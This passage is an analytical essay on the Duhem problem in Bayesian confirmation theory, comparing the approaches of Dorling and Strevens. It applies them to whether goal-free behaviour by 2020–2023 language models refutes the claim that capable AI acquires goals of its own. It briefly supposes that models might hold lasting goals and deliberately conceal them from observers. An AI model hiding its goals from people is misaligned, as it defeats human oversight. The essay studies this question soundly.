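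In the Freud example, as Dorling tells it, Freud inferred from a patient's childhood dream about white wolves that the patient had seen his parents having sex in a particular position. The parents denied ever having considered that position. Freud could answer that they had repressed the memory. But if the theory is false and the parents are honest, we would expect them to deny it. Dorling thought cases like these were typical of the social sciences, where someone can usually find a plausible alternative that fits the awkward fact.

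Dorling did not want people to use his calculation to justify ignoring failed predictions. In a 1979 passage quoted in *The Duhem Problem*, he describes his paper as an attack on the "cavalier attitude" to refutations that he saw in Lakatos and others. He would excuse that attitude only under strict conditions, including that the theory's prior probability was well above 0.5 and that no plausible rival could readily explain the result. In the reworked version of 1982, the first of these conditions matters less than the second.

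The thesis chapter identifies a serious weakness in that second condition. If the method protects a theory only when it has no good competitor, it helps least in a contest between two strong rivals, where people most need it. This is partly right. The formulas still give an answer when r is 1, but the answer then depends heavily on how much one already trusted the auxiliary, which the calculation does not settle. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, makes a broader complaint, comparing the whole exercise to a homework problem in which one looks for numbers that yield the accepted verdict.

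### A theory that survived its rivals

A theory can also survive a result that is consistent with its rivals. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, whom Hartmann (2024) credits with popularising Dorling's solution, give an example from chemistry in their 1989 textbook *Scientific Reasoning*. In 1815 William Prout suggested that hydrogen is the building block of the other elements. If so, every atomic weight should be a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's should have been 36, but chemists measured 35.83. Prout and his ally Thomson kept the hypothesis and blamed the measurements.

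Howson and Urbach gave Prout's hypothesis a prior probability of 0.9 and the accuracy of the measurements 0.6. They calculated that measuring chlorine's atomic weight as 35.83 should have lowered these to 0.878 and 0.073. Dorling's two formulas give 0.78 and 0.13 instead, with r equal to 1 because, if Prout was wrong, chlorine could weigh anything in that region and accurate measurements were as likely to give 35.83 as inaccurate ones.

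The difference comes from the third assumption. Howson and Urbach's figures follow if 35.83 is twice as likely when Prout is right and the measurements are poor as it is when Prout is wrong. This is sensible because poor measurements of a true weight of 36 will tend to land near 36. The Bayes factor for Prout's hypothesis is then 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, so its odds fall from 9 to 7.2, a probability of 0.878. The result has a relative likelihood of 0.1 if the measurements are accurate and 0.9 × 2 + 0.1, or 1.9, if they are not. The odds that they are accurate therefore fall from 1.5 to 0.079, a probability of 0.073.

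If Prout's hypothesis starts at 0.7, the two probabilities end at 0.65 and 0.21. The order stays the same, so Howson and Urbach considered their conclusion robust. The hypothesis was wrong, though, and chemists on the Continent had doubted it from the beginning. The calculation shows that a chemist who began with Howson and Urbach's priors could reasonably have kept the hypothesis, but not that those priors were good.

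Dorling gives another case in which r is 1, and it resembles the dispute about AI more closely. Two physicists, Holt and Clauser, ran experiments to test quantum theory against "local hidden variable" theories. The rival theories put an upper limit on certain correlations between particles, and quantum theory predicted that the correlations would exceed it. Holt ran his experiment first and did not find the excess. Dorling supposes that the physicists had given a probability of 0.45 to quantum theory and 0.8 to the assumption that Holt's apparatus was sensitive enough to detect the excess. Because an insensitive apparatus would have found no excess even if quantum theory were true, Holt's result lowers the probability of quantum theory to 0.14 rather than to zero. The probability of the assumption about the apparatus falls to 0.69.

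Clauser then found the excess, using a different apparatus that Dorling supposes the physicists trusted less, with a probability of 0.5. Early results with a 1% chance of being a fluke were enough to raise the probability of quantum theory from 0.14 to 0.89, and to lower the probability that Holt's apparatus had been sensitive enough to below 0.1. The fall to 0.14 was the correct response to Holt's result, and reversing it soon afterwards was also correct, because a positive result is very hard to explain if the effect does not exist, while a problem with the apparatus could always explain a negative one.

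### What doubters of the core claim expected

To apply the formulas to language models, we need a value of r for E. The simplest approach is to take the models' broad capability as given. Hardly anyone on either side expected training a program to predict text to produce so much general ability. If both sides found it equally surprising, its low probability is a common factor that cancels, like the one chance in 20 for the moon.

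Someone who denied C but thought the models were a fair test would have predicted E, the absence of goals. If capability doesn't generally bring goals, a capable system that nobody has given goals should not have them. So r should be close to 1. This is easy to say in hindsight, so it is worth checking against what people who doubted C wrote before GPT-3.

The clearest statement came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) criticised the organisation where Yudkowsky worked, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He objected, among other things, that it had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps, for example, is a tool that plans routes better than people do. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can follow or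 ignore. It has no reason to trick anyone into taking a particular road. According to Karnofsky, both kinds of program calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The difference is that an agent is then instructed to carry out the action, while a tool is instructed to display the result for a person to consider.

Karnofsky thought that a tool as intelligent as a person was possible, and that it "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", since practically all existing software could already run this way. He also noted that Omohundro had assumed the opposite in defining AI. Yudkowsky had earlier considered an AI that only answers questions, and had replied that even this would need goals to decide how to think and which knowledge to acquire. So years before GPT-3, the two disagreed about whether a system that answers a very wide range of questions would need goals.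 On that narrow point, the language models of 2020 to 2023 largely matched what Karnofsky's view implied.

Language models such as GPT-4 did not match Karnofsky's description of a tool in every way. He expected a tool to show its reasoning openly and programmers to keep choosing an action separate from carrying it out. Nobody hand-coded GPT-4's procedure for choosing its answers, and nobody could simply read it off. Karnofsky allowed that some routes to human-level AI might rule out a tool mode, such as copying a human mind as a "black box" and then enhancing it. A model trained to imitate human writing is somewhat closer to that example than Google Maps is. Someone who doubted C for Karnofsky's reasons, and then learned how developers had made GPT-4, would have had some reason to be less sure that it had no goals.

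In 2016 Karnofsky, who had been a well-known doubter, reported in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had changed his mind about the potential risks from advanced AI. That change belongs in the prior for C and does not lower r, because it concerns whether C is false, while r depends on what follows if C is false. Anyone who moved towards C between 2012 and 2020 should begin with a higher probability for C and leave r as it was.

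Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* made a similar prediction for different reasons. Drexler argued that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task. Together they could do everything people had expected of a superintelligent agent, including creating new AI services, and none would need long-range goals of its own. Because Drexler expected many specialised systems, his view did not suggest a single model that could write poems, answer legal questions and produce code. But given that breadth, his view makes the model's lack of goals unsurprising.

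Another group doubted that people would stop at tools. In the comments under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprinted this part of the essay, one reader listed driverless cars, trading algorithms, autopilots and guided missiles, where speed gives people a reason to let a computer act without asking first. Another reader thought that anyone with the technology for a general tool would also have the technology for a general agent, and that demand for agents would not shrink. Karnofsky had also answered this argument, saying that if the danger came from reckless people who chose to build agents, the remedy was security measures to stop them.

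These commenters' prediction is about what developers will choose to do, so one can accept everything they said and still deny C. If many who denied C expected agents for this reason, it might seem that E should have surprised them too, and that r should be well below 1.

I do not think the point lowers r by much, for two reasons. First, the agents these commenters described, such as driverless cars, pursue goals that people give them, which E does not exclude. Second, the commenters might not have expected developers to make the first broadly capable AI a program that only produces text, but someone who believed C had just as much reason to expect developers to build agents, and so did someone who thought text predictors would make a poor test. If the surprise is equally large for everyone, it cancels out.

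A better argument for a value below 1 is that someone can deny that capability tends to bring goals in general and still think that learning to imitate human text might produce them. One of the assumptions in A is that this kind of training can instil goals, so it could do so even if C is false. A value of 0.5 would mean that people who denied C should have given even odds that the models would show lasting goals of their own. That seems too high for most of them, so r is probably between 0.5 and 1, and closer to 1.

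The value could be as low as in the moon case only if almost everyone who doubted C had been as sure as its supporters that GPT-4 would have goals, and no such group existed. Newton's theory was protected because its rivals did not predict the awkward result either. That protection is missing here, so anyone who cites the moon or Neptune to show that good theories often survive awkward results should explain why the comparison holds.

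### The two readers after the surprise

The table applies the formulas to the two imagined readers, again with illustrative numbers. The row for 0.02 is there for comparison with the moon example.

| Rivals' share (r) | First reader: C | First reader: A | Second reader: C | Second reader: A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before E | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.800 |
| 0.02 | 0.797 | 0.004 | 0.284 | 0.053 |
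| 0.5 | 0.727 | 0.091 | 0.125 | 0.583 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.737 |

If the rival views had accounted for the evidence as poorly as Newton's rivals did, both readers could have kept nearly all their confidence in C and blamed the test. At more realistic values of r, both should lose confidence in C, but by very different amounts.

When r is exactly 1 the formulas become simpler:

o′(C) = P(not-A) × o(C)

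o′(A) = P(not-C) × o(A)

The new odds on C are the old odds times the prior probability that the test was unfair. The first reader had set that probability at 0.5, so the odds fall from 4 to 2. The second had set it at 0.2, so the odds fall from 0.43 to 0.086. The same result comes from taking the four combinations of C and A, removing the one in which both are true, and scaling up the other three until they add to 1. For the first reader, the remaining probabilities are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10. The 0.40 is for a true core claim and an unfair test, and it rises to two thirds after scaling.

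The second reader's trust in the test falls only slightly, from 0.8 to 0.74. This reader thought C was probably false, and a fair test of a false claim should find nothing, so the language models did roughly what this reader expected. The first reader expected a fair test to find goals. Because this one found none, the first reader should now think it was probably unfair.

The commenter who answered Ruthenis estimated the strength of the evidence at about 1.5 or 2 to 1, though on a narrower question than C. If r is 1, a ratio of 2 to 1 against C is right for someone who had given A a probability of one half, and 1.5 to 1 for someone who had given it one third. For the second reader described earlier, the ratio is 5 to 1. People who disagree about how strongly language models count against C may agree about what the models did and what the doubters had predicted, and differ only in how much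 they had trusted the test beforehand.

The shared evidence also pushes the two readers further apart. Before E, the first reader's odds on C were about nine times the second's. After E, with r at 1, they are about 23 times the second's. This follows from the calculation and doesn't show that either reader is being stubborn. But more evidence of the same kind, from models with the same possible defects as a test, can't be relied on to bring them together.

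These figures for C are slightly too low because they were calculated as if E were impossible when C and A are both true. If E instead had a one in ten chance in that case and was certain in the other three combinations of C and A, the first reader's probability for C would end at 0.69 instead of 0.67, and the second's at 0.11 instead of 0.08. The correction matters most to the second reader, who trusted the test, but that trust affects the result more than the correction does. If the second reader had given A a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.8, C would have ended at about 0.18 even without the correction.

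## Strevens's alternative and the dispute over it

Newton's theory survived the moon's acceleration because its rivals could not explain the observed rate either. The philosopher Michael Strevens objects that this goes beyond Duhem's problem, because the rivals' poor performance was separate evidence from the same observation. In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), he set out to calculate the effect of the failed prediction alone. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger 2018), a survey of proposed solutions, says that on Strevens's view, Dorling had avoided the problem instead of solving it.

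Strevens's method needs no estimate of r, the rivals' share. Its critics think it gets this simplicity by ignoring information that scientists need.

### Separating the failure from the rest of the evidence

We can split the moon calculation into two steps. Suppose an astronomer first learns only that Newton's theory and the assumption that friction was negligible are not both true. That rules out a combination with a prior of 0.54, and the probabilities of the other three grow in proportion until they add to 1. The astronomer then learns the actual rate. That rate was one-fiftieth as probable if Newton was wrong and friction was negligible as it was under either of the other two combinations, so the probability of this combination falls almost to zero.

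| | Prior | After learning only that the two are not both true | After learning the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's theory | 0.900 | 0.783 | 0.897 |
| Friction negligible | 0.600 | 0.130 | 0.003 |

The failure substantially lowered the odds of Newton's theory, from 9 to 3.6. The second step restored them almost completely, because the observed rate also counted against most of the rivals to Newton's theory. The final column shows Dorling's result, and the middle column shows Strevens's answer to Duhem's problem.

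In his lecture notes, *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Strevens (2012) explains why he wanted to isolate the first step. Bayes' theorem always assigns new probabilities to C and A. But if all we know about E is that it refutes the pair, we can't tell whether C's probability will rise or fall, because E might also support C in some other way, strongly enough to outweigh the refutation. Saying that the calculation determines where blame falls is correct, but it comes close to restating the problem. Strevens therefore limits himself to cases where E affects C and A only by refuting the two together, and asks what always holds in those cases.

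### The partial posterior

Strevens's term for the middle column is the partial posterior, written Q here. It is the probability C would have if the evidence had told us only that C and A are not both true. Once we know that, C can be true only if A is false. The probability of this combination, before the evidence, was P(C) × (1 − P(A | C)). We divide it by the probability that C and A are not both true:

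Q(C) = P(C) × (1 − P(A | C)) / (1 − P(A | C) × P(C))

For the moon this gives 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46, or 0.783. Swapping C and A in the formula gives the partial posterior of A, which is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46, or 0.130. Because the formula contains P(A | C) instead of P(A), it also works when C and A are not independent.

The odds form is shorter. If C is false, the probability that C and A are not both true is 1. If C is true, that probability is P(not-A | C), the probability that the test was unfair given C. The Bayes factor for C is the ratio of the second probability to the first, so it is also P(not-A | C).

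Both hypotheses always lose probability, unless one of them was already certain or the pair was already ruled out. How much each loses follows from the formula. Writing P(both) for the prior probability that C and A are both true:

loss of C = P(not-C) × P(both) / (1 − P(both))

loss of A = P(not-A) × P(both) / (1 − P(both))

The last fraction is the same in both lines, so each hypothesis loses probability in proportion to how much the reader doubted it beforehand. The first reader thought C had a 0.2 probability of being false and A had 0.5, so C loses 0.13 and A loses 0.33. The second reader thought C had a 0.7 probability of being false and A had 0.2, so C loses 0.22 and A loses 0.06. The more probable hypothesis always loses less. Strevens calls this a Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's gospel which says that those who have much will get more and those who have little will lose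 even that.

The credibility of the auxiliary matters a great deal to the core. If someone starts with C at 0.8 and treats C and A as independent, the partial posterior of C depends on A as follows:

| Prior of A | Partial posterior of C |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 |

Strevens therefore recommends testing a theory with the most credible auxiliaries available. Dietrich and Honenberger accept this advice as useful, though they reject much of the rest of his account. No one had designed language models as a test of C and agreed on that test in advance. If they had, and the first reader had given the test's auxiliaries a probability of 0.95, the same quiet, helpful behavior from chatbots would have lowered that reader's probability for C from 0.8 to 0.17.

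Strevens's formula treats the core hypothesis and the auxiliary alike, so it doesn't matter which one we call the core. Dorling's treatment gives them different roles. Dietrich and Honenberger remark that he asks what rival theories would predict but does not examine alternatives to the auxiliary in the same way. Strevens's equal treatment seems an advantage when people disagree about which hypothesis deserves protection.

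Strevens concedes that his main conclusion, that the less certain hypothesis is more likely to be at fault, is close to a platitude. He thinks it was worth deriving because Quine and others had made even that look doubtful.

### Evidence that weakens the pair without refuting it

C is only a claim about tendencies, so E does not strictly rule out that C and A are both true. In such cases, Strevens uses a rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that applies when experience changes a probability without making anything certain. For example, seeing a cloth briefly by candlelight may make it likely that the cloth is green but leave some chance that it is blue.

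Under Jeffrey's rule, we first settle the new probability that C and A are both true, P′(both). We then leave the proportions inside each alternative as they were. If both are true, C is certainly true. If they are not both true, C has its partial posterior. So:

P′(C) = P′(both) + (1 − P′(both)) × Q(C)

The rule also applies to the baker from the beginning of the report. The recipe and the oven had the same priors as Newton's theory and the assumption about friction, so the partial posteriors are again 0.783 and 0.130. A flat cake was less likely, but still possible, with a good recipe and a sound oven, and it lowered the probability that both were fine from 0.54 to 0.128. The new probability for the recipe is 0.128 + 0.872 × 0.783, or 0.81, and the same calculation with 0.130 gives 0.24 for the oven. Bayes' theorem gave the same figures directly.

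For the two readers, the rule also gives the same small corrections found earlier for the case where E had a one-in-ten chance of occurring even if C and A were both true.

The rule also covers evidence that supports the pair. If something raised the first reader's probability for the pair from 0.40 to 0.60, C would rise from 0.80 to 0.87 and A from 0.50 to 0.67. Strevens notes that both supporting and opposing evidence count for more when the auxiliary is trusted. So someone who thinks GPT-4's lack of goals was strong evidence against C, because GPT-4 was a good test, should, to be consistent, agree that clear goals of its own would have been strong evidence for C.

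### Where the two methods agree

The next table compares the two methods. In each pair of figures, C (or Newton's theory) comes first and A (or the assumption about friction) second. The readers' probabilities are illustrations, as before.

| Case | Priors | Dorling | Strevens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, r = 0.02 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.897 and 0.003 | 0.783 and 0.130 |
| Moon with the priors swapped, r = 0.02 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.560 and 0.067 | 0.130 and 0.783 |
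| First reader, r = 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.727 and 0.091 | 0.667 and 0.167 |
| First reader, r = 1 | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.667 and 0.167 | 0.667 and 0.167 |
| Second reader, r = 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.125 and 0.583 | 0.079 and 0.737 |
| Second reader, r = 1 | 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.079 and 0.737 | 0.079 and 0.737 |

The second row describes someone who was only moderately confident of Newton's theory but very confident that friction was negligible. By Strevens's formula they should give up Newton's theory, whereas by Dorling's they should give up the assumption about friction. An astronomer who knew how badly the rivals to Newton's theory did would be wrong to stop at Strevens's figure. Strevens could agree, because his figure is an answer to a narrower question than what the astronomer should now believe.

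The methods agree exactly when r is 1. E is then equally probable under the three combinations of C and A that the refutation leaves possible, so learning E doesn't change their relative probabilities, and the second step of the moon calculation has no effect.

The converse is also true. E leaves C at its partial posterior only if E is as probable when C is true and A is false as it is, on average, when C is false. E leaves A at its partial posterior only if E is as probable when A is true and C is false as it is, on average, when A is false. Unless one of the three combinations left after the refutation had no probability to begin with, both conditions hold only if E is equally probable under all three. So the methods agree about both hypotheses exactly when E provides no information about them beyond the fact that they aren't both true.

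Dorling's own approach led him to the same formulas for crucial experiments, in which someone deliberately tests a theory against its main rival and the rival predicts the result. In those cases, he wrote, the more probable hypothesis loses proportionally the least probability, as philosophers would naively expect. The more probable hypothesis could take most of the blame in the swapped moon case only because the rivals did badly too.

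GPT-3 resembled a crucial experiment on C in the respect that matters, though nobody set it up as one, because people who denied C had described capable systems without goals years earlier. If r for the language models is close to 1, the choice between Dorling and Strevens makes little difference to the readers' figures. At r = 0.5 the difference is moderate. It is always in the same direction, because rivals that do less well leave C with more probability, and A with less, than refutation alone would.

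### Fitelson and Waterman's lottery

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman (2005), in *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited*, argued that Strevens's condition is much stronger than it looks. They proved that wherever it holds, the priors alone determine which hypothesis takes more of the blame. The formulas for the two losses contain only the prior doubt about C, the prior doubt about A and the prior probability that both are true, so E affects the losses only by refuting the pair.

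Real evidence is often more informative than that, and they gave an example, which Dietrich and Honenberger reproduce. A lottery has 11 tickets, each equally likely to win. Hypothesis H is that the winner is one of tickets 1 to 5 or ticket 11, and hypothesis A is that it is one of tickets 4 to 9. Each covers six tickets, so each has a probability of 6/11, or about 0.55. Both are true only if ticket 4 or 5 wins.

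We then learn that the winner is among tickets 1 to 3 or 6 to 9. This rules out tickets 4 and 5 and so refutes the combination of H and A. Of the seven remaining tickets, three make H true and four make A true.

| | Prior | Partial posterior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 6/11 (0.55) | 4/9 (0.44) | 3/7 (0.43) |
| A | 6/11 (0.55) | 4/9 (0.44) | 4/7 (0.57) |

H and A start with equal probabilities, and Strevens's formula keeps them equal. Conditioning on the full evidence makes them unequal and even raises the probability of A, which the partial posterior can never do. The evidence rules out tickets 10 and 11 as well as 4 and 5. Ticket 11 would have made H true and A false, so ruling it out lowers the probability of H. Ticket 10 would have made both false, so ruling it out raises the probability of both.

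The lottery example is a decisive objection to using the partial posterior for one's final beliefs. Nobody holding a ticket would ignore the news about tickets 10 and 11 merely because it was not part of the refutation. The example is a weaker objection to the partial posterior itself. The correct probability would be 4/9 if we knew only that tickets 4 and 5 had lost, and the lottery breaks the condition under which Strevens said the partial posterior would also match the full posterior.

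That leaves open how often the condition holds in science. Dietrich and Honenberger think that a case as simple as the lottery suggests it holds in a rather narrow range of cases. They side with Fitelson and Waterman in preferring Dorling's "woolier" approach, which allows any information that might bear differently on the two hypotheses. They agree with Duhem that logic alone cannot divide the blame, and they think every proposed solution works by adding information. Strevens adds only priors, and they consider it unhelpful to stop there. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* (2024), which compares the two models, also favors Dorling's.

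### Strevens's reply and the rejoinder

Strevens replied in 2005 that his critics had attributed too strong an assumption to him. He had assumed only that the relevant probability ratios were approximately equal, and only in a limited class of cases. He also proved a bound on the error this approximation could cause.

If E's probabilities under the three surviving combinations differ by a factor of at most 1.25, then the odds on C after E differ from the partial posterior's odds by at most the same factor. For the first reader, the partial posterior gives odds of 2, so the correct odds lie between 1.6 and 2.5, a probability between 0.62 and 0.71. That is accurate enough for most purposes. In the moon example the factor is 50, and the bound is too wide to be of much use. In the lottery no such bound exists, because the evidence has probability zero under one of the three combinations, ticket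 10.

In *Comparative Bayesian Confirmation and the Quine–Duhem Problem*, Fitelson and Waterman (2007) called Strevens's reply useful but thought it did not properly address their most important worries. They ended with a revised challenge to his approach.

When two hypotheses have close priors, approximate equality may not settle which takes more of the blame, because even a good approximation of each posterior can give the wrong answer. Suppose someone gave C a prior of 0.80 and A a prior of 0.78. Refutation alone takes C to 0.47 and A to 0.42, so A takes slightly more of the blame. But r could be slightly higher than 1, since a poor test may sometimes produce a false appearance of goals. If r is 1.2, C ends at 0.43 and A at 0.46, so C takes more of the blame. The first and second readers avoid this problem because each trusted one hypothesis much more than the other.

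It is also hard to know when the approximation is good. One attraction of the partial posterior is that it contains no likelihoods, so it appears to avoid what is usually the hardest estimate in a Duhem problem, the probability of the evidence if the core is false. That probability depends on which rival theories one counts, and Dietrich and Honenberger report Deborah Mayo's complaint that an ingenious person can make it larger or smaller by lengthening or shortening the list of rivals. But to know that Strevens's formula applies, one has to judge that E bears on C and A only through the refutation, and so that E is about equally probable under each surviving combination. For the language models, this means judging that r is about 1. Strevens raises a version of this worry in a note to his lectures, asking whether such informal reasoning already assumes a solution to the problem. He answers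 "Touché" and refers readers to his 2001 paper for a more careful statement.

So the method still requires asking what doubters of C expected, but it makes the question easier. One need only decide whether r is close to 1, and the writings of Karnofsky and Drexler are good enough evidence for that, though they would be much poorer evidence for an exact value.

Some Bayesians prefer not to divide the blame. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) treats a theory and its auxiliaries as one composite model and scores it by its marginal likelihood, the average probability it gives to the evidence. The composite of C and A scored very low. Such scores may be enough for a scientist who only wants to choose between complete models of the same data, but they don't help someone who wants to know about future AI. A is about the language models of 2020 to 2023, and whether it is true matters for later systems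 mainly because of what that implies about C. To say anything about those systems, one has to extract a probability for C from the composites that contain it, and at r = 1 the three surviving composites all have the same score.

### What this means for the language models

If r is near 1, E shows that C and A are very probably not both true, but does not itself favour either. How far the probability of each falls depends on what a person believed before. Someone who started with both at 0.8 would end with both at 0.44.

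The behaviour of GPT-4 alone does not justify either the claim that language models refuted the classic worry or the claim that they are obviously irrelevant to it. The two sides must disagree about the priors or about evidence other than E.

If E rules out C and A both being true, their probabilities cannot add to more than 1, whatever a person's priors were and whether or not they considered C and A independent. The first reader's add to 0.83 and the second's to 0.82. Someone who still gives C a probability of 0.8 can give A no more than 0.2. (If they leave some chance that both are true in spite of E, the limit rises by that amount.) They should therefore be fairly confident that at least one of the four conditions for a fair test failed, and they cannot consistently grant that the models were probably a fair test.

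When a failed prediction doesn't show which claim is wrong, scientists usually look for another observation that will. Dietrich and Honenberger give an example from early genetics, taken from the philosopher Lindley Darden. In 1905 Lucien Cuénot bred hybrid yellow mice with each other. The theory at the time predicted three yellow mice for every one of another colour, but he got about 2.55, and he could never obtain a yellow mouse that bred true. Cuénot proposed that the sex cells did not combine at random, and Thomas Hunt Morgan proposed that they were not pure. W. E. Castle and C. C. Little blamed an unstated assumption, that all the offspring were equally likely to survive. If embryos with two yellow factors died, litters should be smaller than usual, and they were. This supported Castle and Little's explanation, which the ratio alone had not distinguished from the other two.

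Another approach is to measure how reliable the test is. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, which Dietrich and Honenberger also discuss, a researcher expects a cell to be stained, but it looks unstained through a microscope that may be at fault. The researcher doesn't know which of two microscopes is in use, but can try each of them on 100 cells known to be stained and 100 known to be unstained. In Sober's figures, one microscope makes 6 of the stained cells look unstained and the other makes 14 look unstained, while nearly all the unstained cells look unstained through both. With error rates like these, the researcher should mostly blame the hypothesis about the cell, whichever microscope was used.

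For language models, the equivalent would be to deliberately train lasting goals into some models and count how often people who did not know about the training noticed anything in ordinary use. If they nearly always noticed, we could be much surer that observers would have seen any goals in the models of 2020 to 2023, and E would count more heavily against C. If they rarely noticed, the first reader's doubts about the test would have better support. Even a perfect detection rate would not show whether predicting text instils goals on its own.

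## Several auxiliaries, and auxiliaries linked to the core

The calculations so far simplify in two ways. They treat A as a single assumption, but A is true only if all four conditions for a fair test hold: the models were capable enough, predicting text can instil goals, chat left room for goals to show, and observers would have noticed them. Both readers also took A to be independent of C, but some of the reasons people had for believing C were also reasons to think language models would be a fair test of it.

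### Four conditions instead of one

Suppose, again for illustration, that someone gives each of the four conditions a probability of 0.8 and considers them independent. None of them looks especially doubtful, but the probability that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If this person also gives C a probability of 0.8, and r is 1, E has the following effect.

| | Before E | After E |
|---|---|---|
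| C | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Each condition | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| All four conditions (A) | 0.41 | 0.12 |

E shows that at least one of five claims is false. All five started out equally probable, so they share the blame equally. This person should now be 88% sure that the test was unfair, while still thinking that each condition probably held. This reasoning is sound, but it can be maddening in an argument, because an opponent can get the person to agree, one condition at a time, that each is likely and find that they still blame the test.

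Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, gives an example from psychology. He imagines testing a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. The experimenter makes some students anxious by telling them, falsely, that they failed an exam. The students then make up stories about pictures, and the experimenter scores the stories for signs of wanting company. The prediction depends on the false grade making students anxious, on the stories revealing what they want, and on nothing else interfering. But a top student might be angry instead of anxious, and a weak student might be used to failing. Meehl thinks such assumptions are often about as doubtful as the theory, so the probability that they are all true can be well below the theory's. If the prediction fails, the experimenter has learned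 little about the theory.

The same doubts also weaken the prediction. If E is certain except when C and A are both true, the chance that the models would show goals is the probability of C times the probability of A. In the next table, C and every condition each have a probability of 0.8, and the number of conditions varies.

| Number of conditions | A before E | Chance that the models would show goals | C after E |
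|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.77 |

A longer list of conditions protects C better, but only because it made the prediction less likely to come true. Someone with four conditions should have said in 2019 that E was the more likely outcome, meaning that capable language models would probably not show goals.

This gives a simple consistency check. Write p for the probability that someone gave, before seeing the models, to their showing goals. On the same assumptions:

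P(C given E) = (P(C) − p) / (1 − p)

The formula doesn't depend on the number of conditions or on whether they are independent. Someone who gave C 0.8 and would have bet on goals at 0.7 ends with C at 0.33. That person can't avoid this result by listing four doubtful conditions afterwards, because nobody who took those doubts seriously would have made the bet.

A list of conditions also protects C only to the extent that the doubts about them are separate. If the four conditions either all hold or all fail, A has a probability of 0.8, and the probability of C falls to 0.44, as it would with a single condition. If at most one of them can fail, A has a probability of only 0.2, and the probability of C falls only to 0.76. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Some failures do exclude each other, such as weakness and deliberate concealment.

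Dorling noticed that a low probability for the auxiliary helps save the theory, but he thought that scientists seldom knowingly rely on an auxiliary they believe is probably false. When they do, a result that matches one theory can count as evidence for its rival. General relativity's figure for the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, 42 to 43 seconds of arc per century, agrees with the astronomers' measurement. The physicist Dicke had a rival theory whose prediction differed by about 5 seconds. He argued that astronomers would probably revise their figure by several seconds in his favour, so the exact agreement with general relativity was weak evidence for his own theory. Dorling thinks this reasoning was correct, although later measurements ruled Dicke's theory out.

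With A at 0.41, E could have supported C in the same way only if an unfair test was more than three times as likely to show no goals when C is true as when C is false. There is no obvious reason to believe that. A long list of conditions can make E weak evidence against C, but it doesn't make E evidence for C.

### When A depends on C

Dorling treated Newton's theory and the assumption about friction as independent. This seems right, because the strength of the tides' drag on the earth has little to do with which theory of gravity is true. He thought that reading the auxiliary narrowly enough could make independence hold in every realistic case he had examined. Strevens objected that hypotheses that have long been used together are not independent.

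Suppose the baker's first cake had come out well. Beforehand, the baker gave the oven a 0.6 probability of being sound, whether or not the recipe was right. After the good cake, that probability is 0.87 if the recipe is right but still 0.6 if it is wrong. The success favoured the combination of a good recipe and a sound oven, so believing in one is now a reason to believe in the other. A theory and an auxiliary with a long record of joint successes can become very closely linked in this way.

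C and A had no such record in 2020, since nobody had used language models to make successful predictions about AI's goals. But two hypotheses can be linked without such a record. In an example of Dorling's, someone at a well-run laboratory for extrasensory perception (ESP) guesses a thousand cards correctly. The auxiliary is that nobody cheated and that the psychological conditions were ideal. If ESP is real and works as its defenders say, the best laboratories exclude cheating and conditions are hardly ever ideal, so a perfect score should almost never happen. If ESP is not real, cheating must have been a serious possibility at such laboratories, and a perfect score is less surprising. The perfect score therefore counts against ESP, which we would miss if we treated the theory and the auxiliary as independent.

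In Strevens's formula, the only probability of A that affects the probability of C is the probability of A given C. Gershman's *How to never be wrong* gives a reason to expect this to differ from the overall probability of A, which is that auxiliaries tend to belong to particular theories. People thinking about cosmology, for example, don't use assumptions about baseball.

Suppose the first reader decides that, if C is true, the models were a fair test with probability 0.7. C then falls from 0.8 to 0.545, instead of to 0.667. Most of this extra fall comes from the reader's greater overall trust in the test. The combination of C and A now has a probability of 0.56, so A's overall probability can no longer be 0.5. If A has a probability of 0.5 when C is false, its overall probability is 0.66. A reader who gave A 0.66 and saw no link between A and C would have ended with C at 0.576. The link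 itself accounts for the remaining fall of about 0.03, from 0.576 to 0.545.

Whether C makes A more or less likely depends on why someone believes C. Omohundro expected his drives in every architecture, including neural networks. Anyone who believes C for that reason should think that language models were quite a good test of C if C is true. If the probability of A given C is 0.9, C would fall from 0.8 to 0.29. Ruthenis believed that AI would pursue its own goals because humans plot to get what they want, and thought that language models lacked whatever makes humans do this. On that view, A is less likely if C is true. If the probability of A given C is 0.3, C would fall only to 0.74. E therefore does the most damage to the broadest version of the classic argument, which is also the version that sounds most impressive.

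Doubt about the last two conditions limits this damage. Whether chat left room for goals to show, and whether people would have noticed them, has little to do with whether C is true. If each of those has a probability of 0.8, A can't be more probable than 0.64 given C, however strongly C supports the other two conditions, and C ends no lower than 0.59. Following Dorling's advice and restricting A to the last two conditions would make A roughly independent of C. But the first two would then have to move into C, and the classic argument doesn't contain them.

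### The analogy with evolution

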